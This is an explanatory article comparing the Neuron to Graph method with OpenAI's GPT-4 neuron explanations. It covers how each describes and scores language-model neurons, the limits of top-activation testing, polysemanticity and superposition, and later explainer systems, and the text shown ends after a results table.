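# Neuron to Graph and OpenAI's GPT-4 neuron explanations: how they compare and what held up

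## What is Neuron to Graph, and how well does it describe a neuron?

Neuron to Graph (N2G) is a 2023 method for describing what a single neuron in a language model responds to. It takes the texts that the neuron responds to most strongly, cuts them down to the few words that matter for the response, and stores those words as a graph. Researchers can inspect the graph visually or search it with a computer. They can also use it to predict where the neuron will respond in a new text, then score the graph by comparing its predictions with the neuron's actual responses.

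A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most language models are transformers, which alternate between attention layers and MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward) layers. Attention layers carry information from one position in the text to another, and MLP layers transform the information at each position. In this literature, a neuron is one unit in an MLP layer. It outputs a number, called its activation, for every token the model reads, and it "fires" on a token when its activation there is high. The models discussed here read from left to right, so a neuron's activation on a token can depend only on that token and earlier ones.

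### Reading neurons by hand

The older way to find out what a neuron does is to run the model over a lot of text, collect the passages where the neuron fired most strongly, and look for what they have in common. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) did this for 160 neurons, ten from each layer of a 16-layer model. For each neuron, a graduate student read the 25 sentence openings with the highest activations and wrote down every pattern that appeared at least three times. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. In the lower layers, the patterns were mostly shallow. For example, one neuron fired on texts ending in the word "substitutes". In the upper layers, the patterns were more often about meaning. One neuron there fired on passages about television shows, even though the passages had no obvious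 wording in common.

In *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues worked faster, spending one or two minutes on each of 660 neurons and looking at about 20 snippets per neuron. They counted a neuron as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest firings. Even at that pace, one person would need about 300 to 600 hours to get through the 18,432 neurons in the small model that *Neuron to Graph* later studied. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) addresses the same problem of scale by using GPT-4 to read the snippets.

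Besides being slow, the procedure has no built-in way to check its results. A pattern that someone spots in 20 snippets is a guess, and nothing in the procedure scores it. Elhage and colleagues noted that their readers saw few counterexamples, meaning texts that fit the supposed pattern but don't activate the neuron. In a note added after publication, they became more pessimistic because the texts that activate a neuron most show only what it does when it fires strongly. N2G adds a way to score the pattern, but it still has the problem with top texts.

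### Who made it

N2G grew out of Alex Foote's entry to a hackathon that Neel Nanda and Esben Kran judged. As *Results from the interpretability hackathon* describes it, Foote's program cut a text down to the shortest stretch that kept the neuron firing, then used another language model, BERT, to replace words in it. One neuron fired on markup that looks like a link to a figure in a scientific article. Changing a digit in the link left the neuron's activation at 2.90, but removing the opening punctuation reduced it to 0.04. Nanda liked the project but pointed out a mistake. Editing the text after the neuron's peak is uninformative in a model that reads left to right.

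Two papers followed. Foote, Nanda, Kran, Ioannis Konstas and Fazl Barez wrote the short one, *N2G*, which appeared in April 2023 at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICLR. *Neuron to Graph*, the longer version from May 2023, added Shay Cohen as a sixth author. Both versions list Foote and Barez as equal contributors and don't otherwise specify who did what. The version matters when quoting results, because *N2G* tested 50 random neurons per layer, while *Neuron to Graph* tested all of them and added baselines for comparison. The project's web page shows the April table under the May title and all six names.

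### How the method works

The steps are easiest to follow with numbers. The example below is invented, including the neuron.

Suppose a neuron fires on the last token of "Please read the terms of the software licence", with an activation of 8.0. N2G first prunes the text. It finds the token with the highest activation, here "licence", removes the sentences after it and everything before it, and runs the model on what is left. The activation on "licence" alone is 2.0, a quarter of the original, so N2G puts back the token just before it. The activation on "software licence" is 5.0, which is above the authors' chosen cut-off of half the original, so pruning stops.

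Next, N2G measures how much each remaining token matters. It replaces one token at a time with a special padding token and looks at how far the activation falls:

importance = 1 − (activation with the token masked ÷ original activation)

If masking "software" leaves an activation of 1.0, its importance is 1 − 1.0/5.0 = 0.8. The threshold in the April paper is 0.75, so "software" counts as necessary context. (This is the April formula. The May paper prints the fraction upside down, which would give "software" an importance of −4.)

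Ten or so texts are a small sample of what a neuron responds to, so N2G generates more. It blanks out each important token in turn and uses a BERT-type model, trained to fill in missing words, to find likely substitutes. For "software", these might be "source" and "driving". N2G runs the original model on each variant, records the neuron's activations, and puts them on a common scale by dividing them by the neuron's highest activation anywhere in the dataset. If the neuron outputs 4.8 on "source licence" and 0.5 on "driving licence", and its highest activation is 8.0, the scaled activations are 0.6 and about 0.06. Only scaled activations above 0.5 enter the graph, so it leaves out "driving".

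N2G stores the surviving patterns in a trie, a tree in which sequences that begin the same way share a branch. It stores each pattern backwards, so the top layer holds the tokens on which the neuron fires, such as "licence", and the layers below hold the earlier tokens required for it to fire, such as "software" and "source". Where a token of low importance sits between two important ones, N2G stores a wildcard that matches any token. The last important token on each path marks where a match can end and stores the activation to predict, which is 0.625 for "software licence" (5.0 divided by 8.0).

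To predict a neuron's activation on each token in a new text, N2G starts at the top of the trie and works backwards through the preceding tokens. If they match a complete path, it returns the activation stored there. If several paths match, it uses the longest. For example, it predicts an activation of 0.625 on the last token of "She ignored the software licence" and none on the last token of "She lost her driving licence".

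The neuron graph is a simplified drawing of the trie. It omits the wildcards, merges repeated tokens, and shows firing tokens in red and context tokens in blue. In one graph, the neuron fires on "except" when any of a handful of other tokens comes before it. In another, every path to a firing token passes through "out", although the neuron never fires on "out" itself.

With the 50% cut-off, N2G keeps enough context for a fairly strong response but discards context that only strengthens it. In the invented example, something in "Please read the terms of the" raised the activation from 5.0 to 8.0, and N2G discarded it. A graph built this way will tend to be too permissive, and the results suggest that many are.

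### How well the graphs predict

The May experiment used a six-layer model with 3,072 neurons per layer. Its MLP layers use SoLU (softmax linear unit), an activation function that Elhage and colleagues designed so that more neurons would each respond to a single thing. Building graphs for the whole model took about 48 hours on one T4, a modest graphics processor, or a little under ten seconds per neuron.

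The texts came from Neuroscope, Nanda's public database of the 20 passages on which each neuron fires most strongly. N2G built each graph from ten of a neuron's passages, and the researchers tested it on the other ten. They counted a neuron as firing only when its activation was above half its maximum.

Three standard measures then apply. Precision is the share of predicted firings that are real. Recall is the share of real firings that the graph predicts. If a graph predicts ten firings, six of which are real, and the neuron fired eight times, precision is 0.6 and recall is 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is about 0.67 in this example. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a method needs both good precision and good recall to get a good F1.

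A neuron fires on few tokens, even in the texts that activate it most, so a method that always predicted no firing would be right on almost every token. In the April paper, the scores for non-firing tokens are 0.99 or 1.0 in every layer, but they are almost uninformative for this reason, and the scores for firing tokens are the ones that matter.

The authors compared N2G with two cruder methods built from the same kind of examples. Token lookup remembers the highest activation it has seen for each token and predicts that value whenever the token comes up again, whatever the context. The n-gram lookup also remembers the five tokens that came before, and predicts a firing only when all of them match. These are the May results for the first and last layers, averaged over all neurons in the layer:

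| Method | Layer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2G | 0 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Token lookup | 0 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| n-gram lookup | 0 | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| N2G | 5 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| Token lookup | 5 | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| n-gram lookup | 5 | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

(The F1 column doesn't follow from the two columns beside it, because the authors computed F1 for each neuron and then averaged.)

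In layer 0, the average graph gives a decent description of its neuron. It predicts about five in six of the neuron's strong firings, and two thirds of its predictions are right. In layer 5, it still predicts two thirds of the strong firings, but more than six in ten of its predictions are wrong. F1 falls with each layer from 0 to 5. The results from the April sample were slightly better, with F1 falling from 0.74 in layer 0 to 0.42 in layer 5.

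The n-gram lookup predicts a firing only when a run of six tokens exactly matches one that ended in a firing in its examples. The neuron nearly always fires on these matches, so the lookup's precision is 0.97. But exact runs of six tokens seldom recur in new text, so the lookup hardly generalises and misses most real firings, with a recall of 0.13. Token lookup predicts a firing on every token that the neuron fired on in the examples, whatever the context, so it catches most firings but also predicts many that don't happen.

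N2G falls between the two and has a higher F1 than both in every layer. It beats token lookup only on precision; its recall is slightly lower in every layer. You would expect this if the context N2G attaches to each token is mostly right but incomplete. Like N2G's F1, token lookup's declines with depth, roughly halving from 0.53 to 0.27, so neurons in later layers are harder to describe in terms of particular tokens.

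The May paper has some direct evidence on why. It tested 100 neurons from each layer by removing the preceding context bit by bit. Activation depended on the last few tokens in early layers and on a much longer stretch in later ones. One neuron in layer 4 needed both the phrase "category: reptiles" and, some distance away, the token "idae", which ends animal family names such as Gekkonidae (geckos). Later neurons also tend to respond to concepts that can be expressed in many different words. One layer 3 graph in the April paper is a complicated set of long contexts, all related to software licensing. Ten texts won't contain every way of talking about software licences, and N2G matches exact tokens, so it misses new wordings of the same idea.

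BERT's substitutes should help with that, but it's hard to say how much. The comparison includes no version of N2G without them, and N2G's recall isn't higher than plain token lookup's in any layer.

### What the test leaves out

All of these scores come from passages in a neuron's top 20. For this model, Neuroscope searched about two billion tokens (Garde, Kran and Barez, 2023, *DeepDecipher*) and kept 20 passages of 1,024 tokens for each neuron, or roughly one token in 100,000. The test passages were not used to build the graph, but they come from the same tiny, unusual sample of text as the passages that were.

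Precision could well be lower on ordinary text. Every test passage contains at least one strong firing, so a graph that predicts firing too often can still match a fair number of real firings. In ordinary text, real firings are far rarer, but the graph has just as many chances to raise a false alarm. The size of this effect can't be calculated from the published numbers.

N2G also leaves out weaker activations. It treats a neuron as inactive on a token that reaches 45% of the neuron's maximum activation, although the neuron is still passing something on to the rest of the model. Foote and colleagues acknowledge this in their limitations. Garde and colleagues, two of whom also worked on N2G, acknowledge more broadly that a neuron's behaviour on its top texts may not represent its behaviour in general.

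The test also doesn't measure what the neuron is for. N2G masks words in the input and measures how the neuron responds, which is better evidence than a correlation between certain words and high activations. But it never changes the neuron to see how the model responds. Even a graph with perfect precision and recall would show only when the neuron fires, not whether the firing changes anything the model writes.

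### Searching the graphs

Once every neuron in a model has a graph, researchers can query the whole collection, which is hard to do with 18,432 pages of highlighted text. The simplest query is a word search, which DeepDecipher, a website and programming interface, offers for the six-layer model. Garde and colleagues report that eight neurons respond to "apple": five to the company, two to the fruit, and one they couldn't classify. They also count neurons for emotion words (20 for "love", nine for "happy", none for "morose") and treat the counts as a rough gauge of the model's emotional specificity. That interpretation seems doubtful, since "love" is also a much more common word than "morose".

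Neuron to Graph compared the structure of every pair of graphs and found 60 pairs of neurons with more than 90% overlap in both their firing tokens and their context tokens. One of these pairs, a neuron in layer 1 and another in layer 4, had identical graphs.

The most interesting find in Neuron to Graph came from a search for graphs in which the same token appears both as a firing token and as context, since such a neuron may respond to repetition. The search turned up many of these neurons, and one stood out because its tokens were unrelated. It fired on all sorts of words, but only when they were part of a sequence that had already appeared in the text, as in "ab … ab". Researchers already knew of attention components, called induction heads, that detect repeated sequences and help the model continue them, which is part of how a model learns from its own prompt. Neuron to Graph describes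 the neuron as what appears to be an in-context learning neuron.

Finding that neuron by browsing would have taken a lot of luck. Still, the graph doesn't represent repetition. It lists particular tokens and the particular tokens that come before them, and the authors inferred the rule from that list. If a repeated phrase used words outside the list, the graph would predict no activation, even though the neuron would fire if the authors are right.

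## How does OpenAI's GPT-4 method work, and how does it compare?

OpenAI published a method for explaining neurons in English on 9 May 2023, a few weeks after the first N2G paper. GPT-4 reads the texts on which a neuron fires most strongly and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to. It then uses the description to predict the neuron's activations on other texts. The closer the predictions are to the real activations, the higher the description scores. An English description can express a rule like "words from a sequence that has already appeared" in one phrase, whereas a neuron graph can only list examples.

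### The three steps

OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model with 48 layers and 6,400 neurons per layer. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues explain in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023) that OpenAI ran GPT-2 XL on 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens and picked the five that activated each neuron most. GPT-4 received these excerpts as a list of tokens, with the neuron's activation next to each one, and wrote a description such as "mentions of pizza and related food items".

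In the second step, GPT-4 receives the description and a new text, but no activations, and estimates the activation on each token on a scale from 0 to 10. According to *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), the method averages the eleven possible answers, weighted by the probability GPT-4 assigns to each, so a prediction can be a fraction such as 6.3.

The third step is to calculate the explanation score, which is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. The score is 1 if the two rise and fall exactly in proportion and around 0 if they are unrelated.

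The invented neuron from the last section fires on "licence" after "software". Suppose its real activations on "She ignored the software licence" are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10. If GPT-4 predicts 6 on both "software" and "licence" and 0 elsewhere, the correlation is 0.61. If it predicts 4 on "licence" and 0 elsewhere, the correlation is 1, even though 4 is less than half the real value, because correlation depends on the pattern of the activations and not on their overall scale.

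The score also depends on which texts the researchers use. Random text is the more realistic test, but most neurons fire so rarely that a random sample may contain almost nothing to predict. OpenAI therefore also reported "top-and-random" scores, which use five strongly activating excerpts and five random ones. The top excerpts test whether the description covers the neuron's strongest firings, and the random ones penalise descriptions that are too broad. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) give another reason for including top excerpts in *Automated Interpretability*, which is that a neuron with several meanings may have no simple description that works everywhere. Top-and-random scores are higher, but they mostly measure how well GPT-4 explains a neuron's most extreme behaviour.

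OpenAI had a third option, ablation scoring, which measures how much the errors matter to the model. The researchers replace the neuron's real activations with GPT-4's predictions while GPT-2 XL is running, and measure how far this shifts the model's probabilities for the next token. They compare that with the shift from replacing the activations with the neuron's average:

ablation score = 1 − (shift using predicted activations ÷ shift using the average activation)

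If the predictions shift the probabilities by 0.01 and the average shifts them by 0.04, the score is 0.75. A score of 0 means the description is no better than assuming the neuron always outputs its average. Ablation scoring takes a lot of compute, so OpenAI mostly used correlation, which it found to be a reasonable substitute.

Even a perfect ablation score wouldn't show what the neuron is for. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It might cause the model to start the next word with a capital letter, or it might count sentences, and the description would be the same in both cases.

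### What OpenAI found in 2023

GPT-4 described all 307,200 neurons, and most of the descriptions scored poorly. Choi and colleagues give the average score as 0.151. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) puts the number at about 1,700, only 0.6% of the total. Lee and colleagues found that most of the 1,000 best-explained neurons were in the first few layers. OpenAI said that most of its high-scoring neurons were "not very interesting".

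Scores fell in later layers, as they did for N2G, and fell sharply for larger subject models. People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did. But larger explainer models did better than smaller ones, and scores also improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its description after seeing how the neuron responded. These results come from an early 2023 model, so they don't establish a limit on what AI can do with the same task.

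A low score can mean that GPT-4 missed the pattern or that the neuron has no pattern short enough to describe, and Lee and colleagues think both happen.

Like the N2G researchers, OpenAI compared its method with a token-lookup table. OpenAI's table stores each token's average activation instead of its highest, so it predicts a low activation for a token that activates the neuron only in rare contexts. OpenAI also had GPT-4 write descriptions based on the table's top entries. Atkinson and Feucht plot these alternatives against the main method layer by layer, but they give no numbers to compare with N2G's margin over its own table. Dan Mossing, one of the OpenAI researchers, also compared neurons with token baselines to find those that do something less trivial, such as responding to similes.

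### How the two methods compare

| | N2G | GPT-4 explanation method |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Graph of tokens | Short English description |
| Can express | Exact tokens and the context they need | Anything a short phrase can describe |
| Subject model | Six-layer SoLU model, 18,432 neurons | GPT-2 XL, 307,200 neurons |
| Source texts per neuron | 10 passages of 1,024 tokens | 5 excerpts of 64 tokens |
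| Makes predictions by | Matching tokens | Asking GPT-4 |
| Main score | F1 on strong firings | Correlation across all tokens |
| Test texts | 10 other top passages | Usually 5 top and 5 random excerpts |

N2G is much cheaper than OpenAI's method. Lee and colleagues paid about $200 per 1,000 neurons for GPT-4 to describe each neuron five times, using a different prompt each time. OpenAI's original prompt made up about a third of the tokens, so using it alone to describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL would have cost roughly $20,000, before any scoring. At the speed it reached on its six-layer model, N2G would take about 800 hours to process GPT-2 XL on one modest graphics processor, and probably much longer because GPT-2 XL is bigger. N2G's predictions also take almost no compute once the graph exists, while every prediction from an English description requires another run of a language model.

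Foote and colleagues argue that N2G's main advantage is that programs can search and compare its graphs. Searching English descriptions requires searching by meaning, which they consider more complex, and comparing descriptions is even harder.

I would expect this to have been a stronger argument in 2023 than it is now. 

Semantic search cost Lee and colleagues about two cents per 1,000 neurons. They compared the neurons' descriptions using an embedding model, which turns text into numbers that reflect its meaning. Choi and colleagues built a tool that finds and groups neurons by their English descriptions. But exact comparison is still difficult because GPT-4 may describe two identical neurons in different words.

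The argument against N2G is that its lists of exact tokens can't fully capture a topic such as software licensing, which an English explanation can name in two words. Foote and colleagues accept this and suggest using embeddings to match tokens by meaning. That would make the graphs more expressive but also bring back some of the vagueness that exact matching avoids.

### Why the scores can't be ranked

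N2G's first-layer F1 of 0.68 can't be compared directly with OpenAI's average score of 0.151, because F1 and correlation can rank the same sets of predictions in opposite orders. In the software licence example, predicting 6 on both "software" and "licence" gives a correlation of 0.61. N2G's rule counts anything above half the maximum as a firing, so these predictions have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. Predicting 4 on "licence" alone gives a perfect correlation but an F1 of 0, because 4 is below the firing threshold.

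The test texts and the models studied also differ, and N2G's model had an activation function meant to make its neurons easier to interpret. Only a test of both methods on the same neurons, with the same texts and measure, could show which describes neurons better. No such test seems to have been published.

### Checking the best descriptions

Huang and colleagues tested OpenAI's descriptions with precision and recall, the measures N2G uses. They sampled 300 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8, so these descriptions should have been among the method's best.

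To look for false alarms, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each description and put them into sentences, then checked whether the neuron activated. To look for misses, they searched a large body of text for tokens that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the description covered them. They checked the test sentences by hand and found over 95% valid.

Precision averaged 0.64, recall 0.50 and F1 0.56. On average, a neuron failed to activate on more than a third of the examples that fitted its description, and the description missed half of the examples that did activate it. One neuron described as responding to days of the week activated on "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and another described as responding to four-digit years activated on "1959" but not "2003".

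These F1 scores aren't comparable with N2G's either. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, which makes high recall harder to achieve than N2G's threshold does, because a description has to account for weak activations too. They also tested only the top 0.6% of neurons, while N2G's averages cover every neuron in a layer.

Their explanation for how a bad description can get a high score is convincing. Imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000", with the description "years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the description predicts is wrong. But the five top excerpts all contain "2000", and the error shows up only if one of the five random excerpts happens to contain "2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 does, the chance of catching the error is about 0.5%. Among the 300 neurons, the explanation score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1, so it was useless for telling which of these descriptions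 were more accurate. (It might do better across all neurons, since these 300 all had similar scores.)

They also tested whether the neurons affect how the model uses a concept. In their example, a model correctly completes "The year after 2023 is". A researcher would run it on the same prompt with the year 2000, record a neuron's activation, and insert that activation while the model processes the 2023 prompt. If the neuron represents the year, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001.

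They ran their tests in the same way, swapping both single neurons and groups of neurons on tasks such as converting units, choosing verb tenses and naming capital cities. On most tasks, except with numbers, choosing neurons by GPT-4's descriptions and scores worked about as well as choosing them at random. Choosing neurons that activated strongly on the relevant tokens and weakly on others worked far better. That method had the advantage of using activations from the test inputs, but its success shows that there were relevant neurons to find. The information it uses is also closer to what N2G records, although nobody has run this test with neuron graphs.

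Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer in the expected way. This is also a problem for N2G, because if concepts are spread over hundreds of neurons, even a perfect description of one neuron explains very little about the model's behaviour.

### Would a formal language work better?

Some of the errors arise because English is ambiguous. Huang and colleagues note that more than 30% of OpenAI's descriptions contain the phrase "related to". It is unclear, for example, whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" includes all Italian food or just pizza toppings, and whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks. The researchers suggest that an existing formal language, such as a programming language, might describe neurons better.

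They don't discuss N2G, but it seems to fit the suggestion. A neuron graph makes a definite prediction for every token in a text, without anyone having to interpret the graph first. Its mistakes are therefore easy to count, though not necessarily rare.

In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested a more flexible formal language. Like N2G, it can specify an exact string, but it can also specify all forms of a word or a category such as colours. GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions of the same sparse autoencoder features in this language and in English. These features are a later alternative to neurons, so the experiment tests the languages, not N2G.

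The formal descriptions were about as accurate as the English ones overall, and they scored better than descriptions from an OpenAI-style prompt on several measures. The formal language may not be the only reason, since the formal version also used a newer prompt layout and ten example texts instead of five. The formal descriptions were also more consistent. When GPT-4o-mini described the same feature from different samples of text, it produced identical formal descriptions 34% of the time, compared with 12% for the OpenAI-style prompt and never for a newer English prompt. This supports Foote and colleagues' point about comparing neurons, although 34% is still low.

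Huang and colleagues worried that people would need special training to read formal descriptions. In a study with 24 AI experts, a short introduction and one example were generally enough for them to understand the descriptions. The descriptions of later layers relied more on categories, which N2G doesn't have. Formal descriptions can evidently cover abstract concepts, but a list of exact tokens is probably the wrong language for them.

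### Better explainers since GPT-4

Some of the early improvements came from simpler prompts. Lee and colleagues replaced OpenAI's columns of numbers with plain text followed by a list of the most activating tokens. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the new prompt raised the average score on random neurons from 0.096 to 0.125 and used less than half as many tokens. With GPT-4, the difference was not significant (0.121 and 0.124).

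Choi and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce, made a bigger change by training a model to write neuron descriptions. They had GPT-4o-mini write 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 randomly chosen neurons and kept the best-scoring descriptions as training data.

The trained model then wrote 25 descriptions for every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, a much newer model than GPT-2 XL, and a program again kept the best. Sampling many descriptions helps because their quality varies widely. For a neuron that fires on word fragments containing "ab", such as "stab" and "LAB", five descriptions scored 0.04, 0.28, 0.86, 0.01 and 0.08.

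On 100 random neurons, the automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average, and a human expert's scored 0.55. The model that predicted activations for this test had been trained on automated descriptions, which might have favoured them. With an ordinary model making the predictions, the automated descriptions still scored higher, at 0.38 against 0.34. This is progress, since GPT-4 was still behind people in 2023, but the comparison involved one expert, who tried about three descriptions per neuron. The whole process, including scoring, cost about 4.6 cents per neuron.

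The rise from 0.151 to 0.61 exaggerates the improvement. Transluce used a different subject model, different texts and a specially trained predictor. Of its 25 test excerpts per neuron, 20 were top texts, compared with half of OpenAI's. High scores can also be poor evidence that a description captures something the model learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that features from models with random weights can score close to features from trained ones.

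Transluce's descriptions still have the weakness that Huang and colleagues found in OpenAI's. The descriptions are of a neuron's strongest activations, and users found "bible" neurons that were active on texts unrelated to the Bible. Choi and colleagues concluded that they needed a score based on precision, and suggested that some of these neurons may represent more than one concept.

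## What do neurons with several meanings do to both methods?

Both methods have trouble summarising a neuron that responds to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemantic. A neuron that responds to a single thing is called monosemantic. The best-known polysemantic neuron, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024) describes polysemanticity as a major obstacle to breaking a model down into neurons, and OpenAI acknowledged that it may be impossible to describe a highly polysemantic neuron briefly.

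### Polysemanticity and superposition

Researchers observe polysemanticity in neurons, and superposition is a hypothesis about why it happens. According to the hypothesis, a model needs to represent more features (properties of the input, such as "this text is in Dutch") than it has neurons, so it spreads each feature over several neurons and uses each neuron for several features.

Suppose a layer has four neurons, A, B, C and D, and each feature makes a different pair of them fire. There are six pairs, so the layer can represent six features, and each neuron fires for three of them. When one feature is present, later layers can identify it from the pair that fires. But when all four neurons fire, the features could be AB and CD, AC and BD, or AD and BC, so the scheme works only if few features are present at once.

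A neuron can be polysemantic even when its layer has enough neurons for every feature. For example, a layer might have two neurons and two features, cats and cars. If one neuron's activation is cats plus cars and the other's is cats minus cars, both neurons respond to both features, but adding the two activations and halving the result still gives "cats".

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream (the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to) but not in MLP neurons. One reason is that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, as happens when all four neurons fire in the example.

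### How each method loses a meaning

Suppose the invented neuron that fires on "software licence" also fires on cricket scores. GPT-4 has to cover both in a short description. If it mentions only licences, the description misses every firing on cricket. If it writes something broader, like "formal terms and figures", the description covers both but also predicts many firings that don't happen. Listing both, as in "software licences and cricket scores", works for this neuron but stops working as the number of meanings grows.

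N2G can add a separate branch to the graph for each meaning, so it doesn't need one phrase that covers them all. But it can only add branches for meanings that appear in the ten passages it learns from. If two of the neuron's top 20 passages are about cricket, the random split puts both in the test half about 24% of the time. The graph then has no cricket branch, and its recall is lower.

It's worse if cricket scores activate the neuron at 60% of its maximum and licences fill all 20 top passages. 60% counts as a firing under N2G's own rule, but neither the graph nor the test includes any text about cricket, so the graph can get a perfect score while missing one of the neuron's two meanings.

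### The interpretability illusion

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed that top texts can also suggest a meaning that disappears when the source of the texts changes. They ran BERT on four collections of sentences: questions from the website Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels. For each neuron they looked at the ten sentences with the highest activations in a collection. (Their neurons are the 768 numbers in BERT's final summary of a sentence, not units in an MLP layer.)

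Neuron 221's top sentences followed a different pattern in each of three text collections. In the Quora set, they all asked about the meaning of a song. In one of the Wikipedia sets, they began with a date and described an event. In the novels, they described people taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases. A researcher with only one of these collections would have reached a clear but misleading conclusion about the neuron.

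Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons, compared with 14% of randomly chosen sets. But the patterns changed from one collection of text to another, and each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average. Random directions, which are arbitrary weighted combinations of the 768 numbers, also produced patterns 82% of the time, so a pattern in the top sentences is weak evidence that a neuron is a special unit in the model.

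Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together and each collection of sentences in its own region. The top sentences for almost any direction will therefore tend to resemble each other within a collection and differ between collections. So 2.5 patterns may not be 2.5 meanings, because some of the patterns may reflect the choice of texts more than anything the neuron represents.

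Foote and colleagues cite the illusion as a reason to measure how well an explanation predicts a neuron's behaviour. Their measurement guards against patterns that a reader imagines, but not against the illusion, because the passages used to build a graph and those used to test it come from the same top 20. The random excerpts in OpenAI's score help a little more, but five of them will rarely include a neuron's second meaning.

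### What the neuron graphs showed

One of N2G's graphs has three groups of tokens with no connections between them. The groups correspond to variations on the Dutch phrase "de betrokken", the English "a fun, over the top" and the Swedish "kollegers berättigade". GPT-4 would struggle to describe this neuron briefly, while the graph lists all three phrases. Foote and colleagues suggest that this kind of separation could make polysemantic neurons easier to interpret, but say the idea needs more experiments.

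Those experiments would have to account for N2G splitting one meaning into several groups and merging different meanings into one. N2G connects patterns only when they share tokens, so a neuron for software licensing could have separate groups for "software licence" and "terms of use". If a neuron fires on "bank" in texts about rivers and texts about money, its graph would join the two meanings at "bank".

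The 60 pairs of neurons with near-identical graphs raise the question of why a model would use two neurons for the same job. Foote and colleagues offer two possible explanations. One is superposition, which spreads features over several neurons. The other is dropout, a training technique that randomly switches neurons off. A model trained this way may learn to keep important features in more than one neuron, so that losing one does little damage.

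Superposition seems to be the weaker explanation, because it predicts neurons that share some of their features, as A and B do in the four-neuron example, whereas these pairs share nearly all of them. A model short of neurons would gain little from duplicates. But each graph is built from ten passages, so two neurons with the same graph may still differ elsewhere. The pairs also include at most 120 of the model's 18,432 neurons, so they are poor evidence about the model as a whole.

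### Why the choice of model helped N2G

Foote and colleagues chose a SoLU model to reduce polysemanticity. SoLU multiplies each neuron's input by that neuron's share of a softmax, a function that gives most of the total to the largest inputs:

output of neuron i = xᵢ × exp(xᵢ) ÷ (sum of exp(xⱼ) over all neurons j in the layer)

With four neurons and inputs of 4, 1, 1 and 1, the first neuron outputs about 3.5 and each of the others about 0.04. If the inputs are 4, 4, 1 and 1, the first two neurons output only about 1.9 each. Neurons that are active together reduce each other's output, and this creates an incentive to put a feature in one neuron instead of spreading it over several.

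Elhage and colleagues tested SoLU by asking people to examine neurons without knowing which kind of model they came from. They quickly found a plausible explanation for about 60% of neurons in SoLU models, compared with 35% in ordinary models. N2G's scores come from SoLU neurons, which are easier to explain, and Foote and colleagues acknowledge that N2G may capture less of a neuron's behaviour in typical models.

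SoLU may also hide some features. SoLU alone made the models perform worse, so Elhage and colleagues added a step that rescales the layer's outputs to a standard size. That restored performance, but it also amplifies the outputs when every neuron is firing weakly, so the model can store features as patterns of many small activations. Elhage and colleagues concluded that SoLU might make some features easier to interpret by making others even harder to find. N2G would probably miss these hidden features, because it ignores any activation below half of a neuron's maximum.

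### OpenAI's search for better directions

OpenAI looked for directions in activation space to explain instead of single neurons. A direction is a weighted combination of a layer's neurons, such as 0.8 times one neuron's activation minus 0.3 times another's. If a feature is spread over several neurons, the right direction could respond to that feature alone.

According to Atkinson and Feucht, the search starts from a random direction. GPT-4 describes the direction and predicts its activations, as it does for a neuron. The program then holds those predictions fixed and adjusts the direction so that its real activations match them more closely. It repeats these steps with a new description each time. In layer 10, the resulting directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The average direction scored higher than about 98.5% of the neurons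 OpenAI had explained.

This shows that the layer contains directions GPT-4 can describe well, so poor descriptions weren't the only reason for its low scores on neurons. It doesn't show that the model being explained uses those directions. The search adjusts each direction to fit its explanation, so it may end up with whichever directions are easiest to describe. A handful of good directions could also leave most of the layer unexplained. Sparse autoencoders, which later became the standard approach, learn a large set of directions together and are trained to reconstruct the layer's activations from them.

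### Several descriptions for one neuron

A simpler response is to keep explaining individual neurons but allow each more than one description. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) built a system in which language models do this in stages. One model reads the texts that activate a neuron most and writes a long explanation that includes every plausible pattern. Another splits the explanation into single conditions, and a clustering step groups those with similar meanings. A further model then revises each group's description several times, using a correlation score like OpenAI's as feedback.

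They tested four layers in each of three models:

| Model | Meanings per neuron | Score before revision | Score after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5–5.5 | 0.33–0.46 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.2–2.5 | 0.45–0.60 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.3–2.4 | 0.46–0.49 | 0.56–0.59 |

(Each range runs from the lowest layer average to the highest.)

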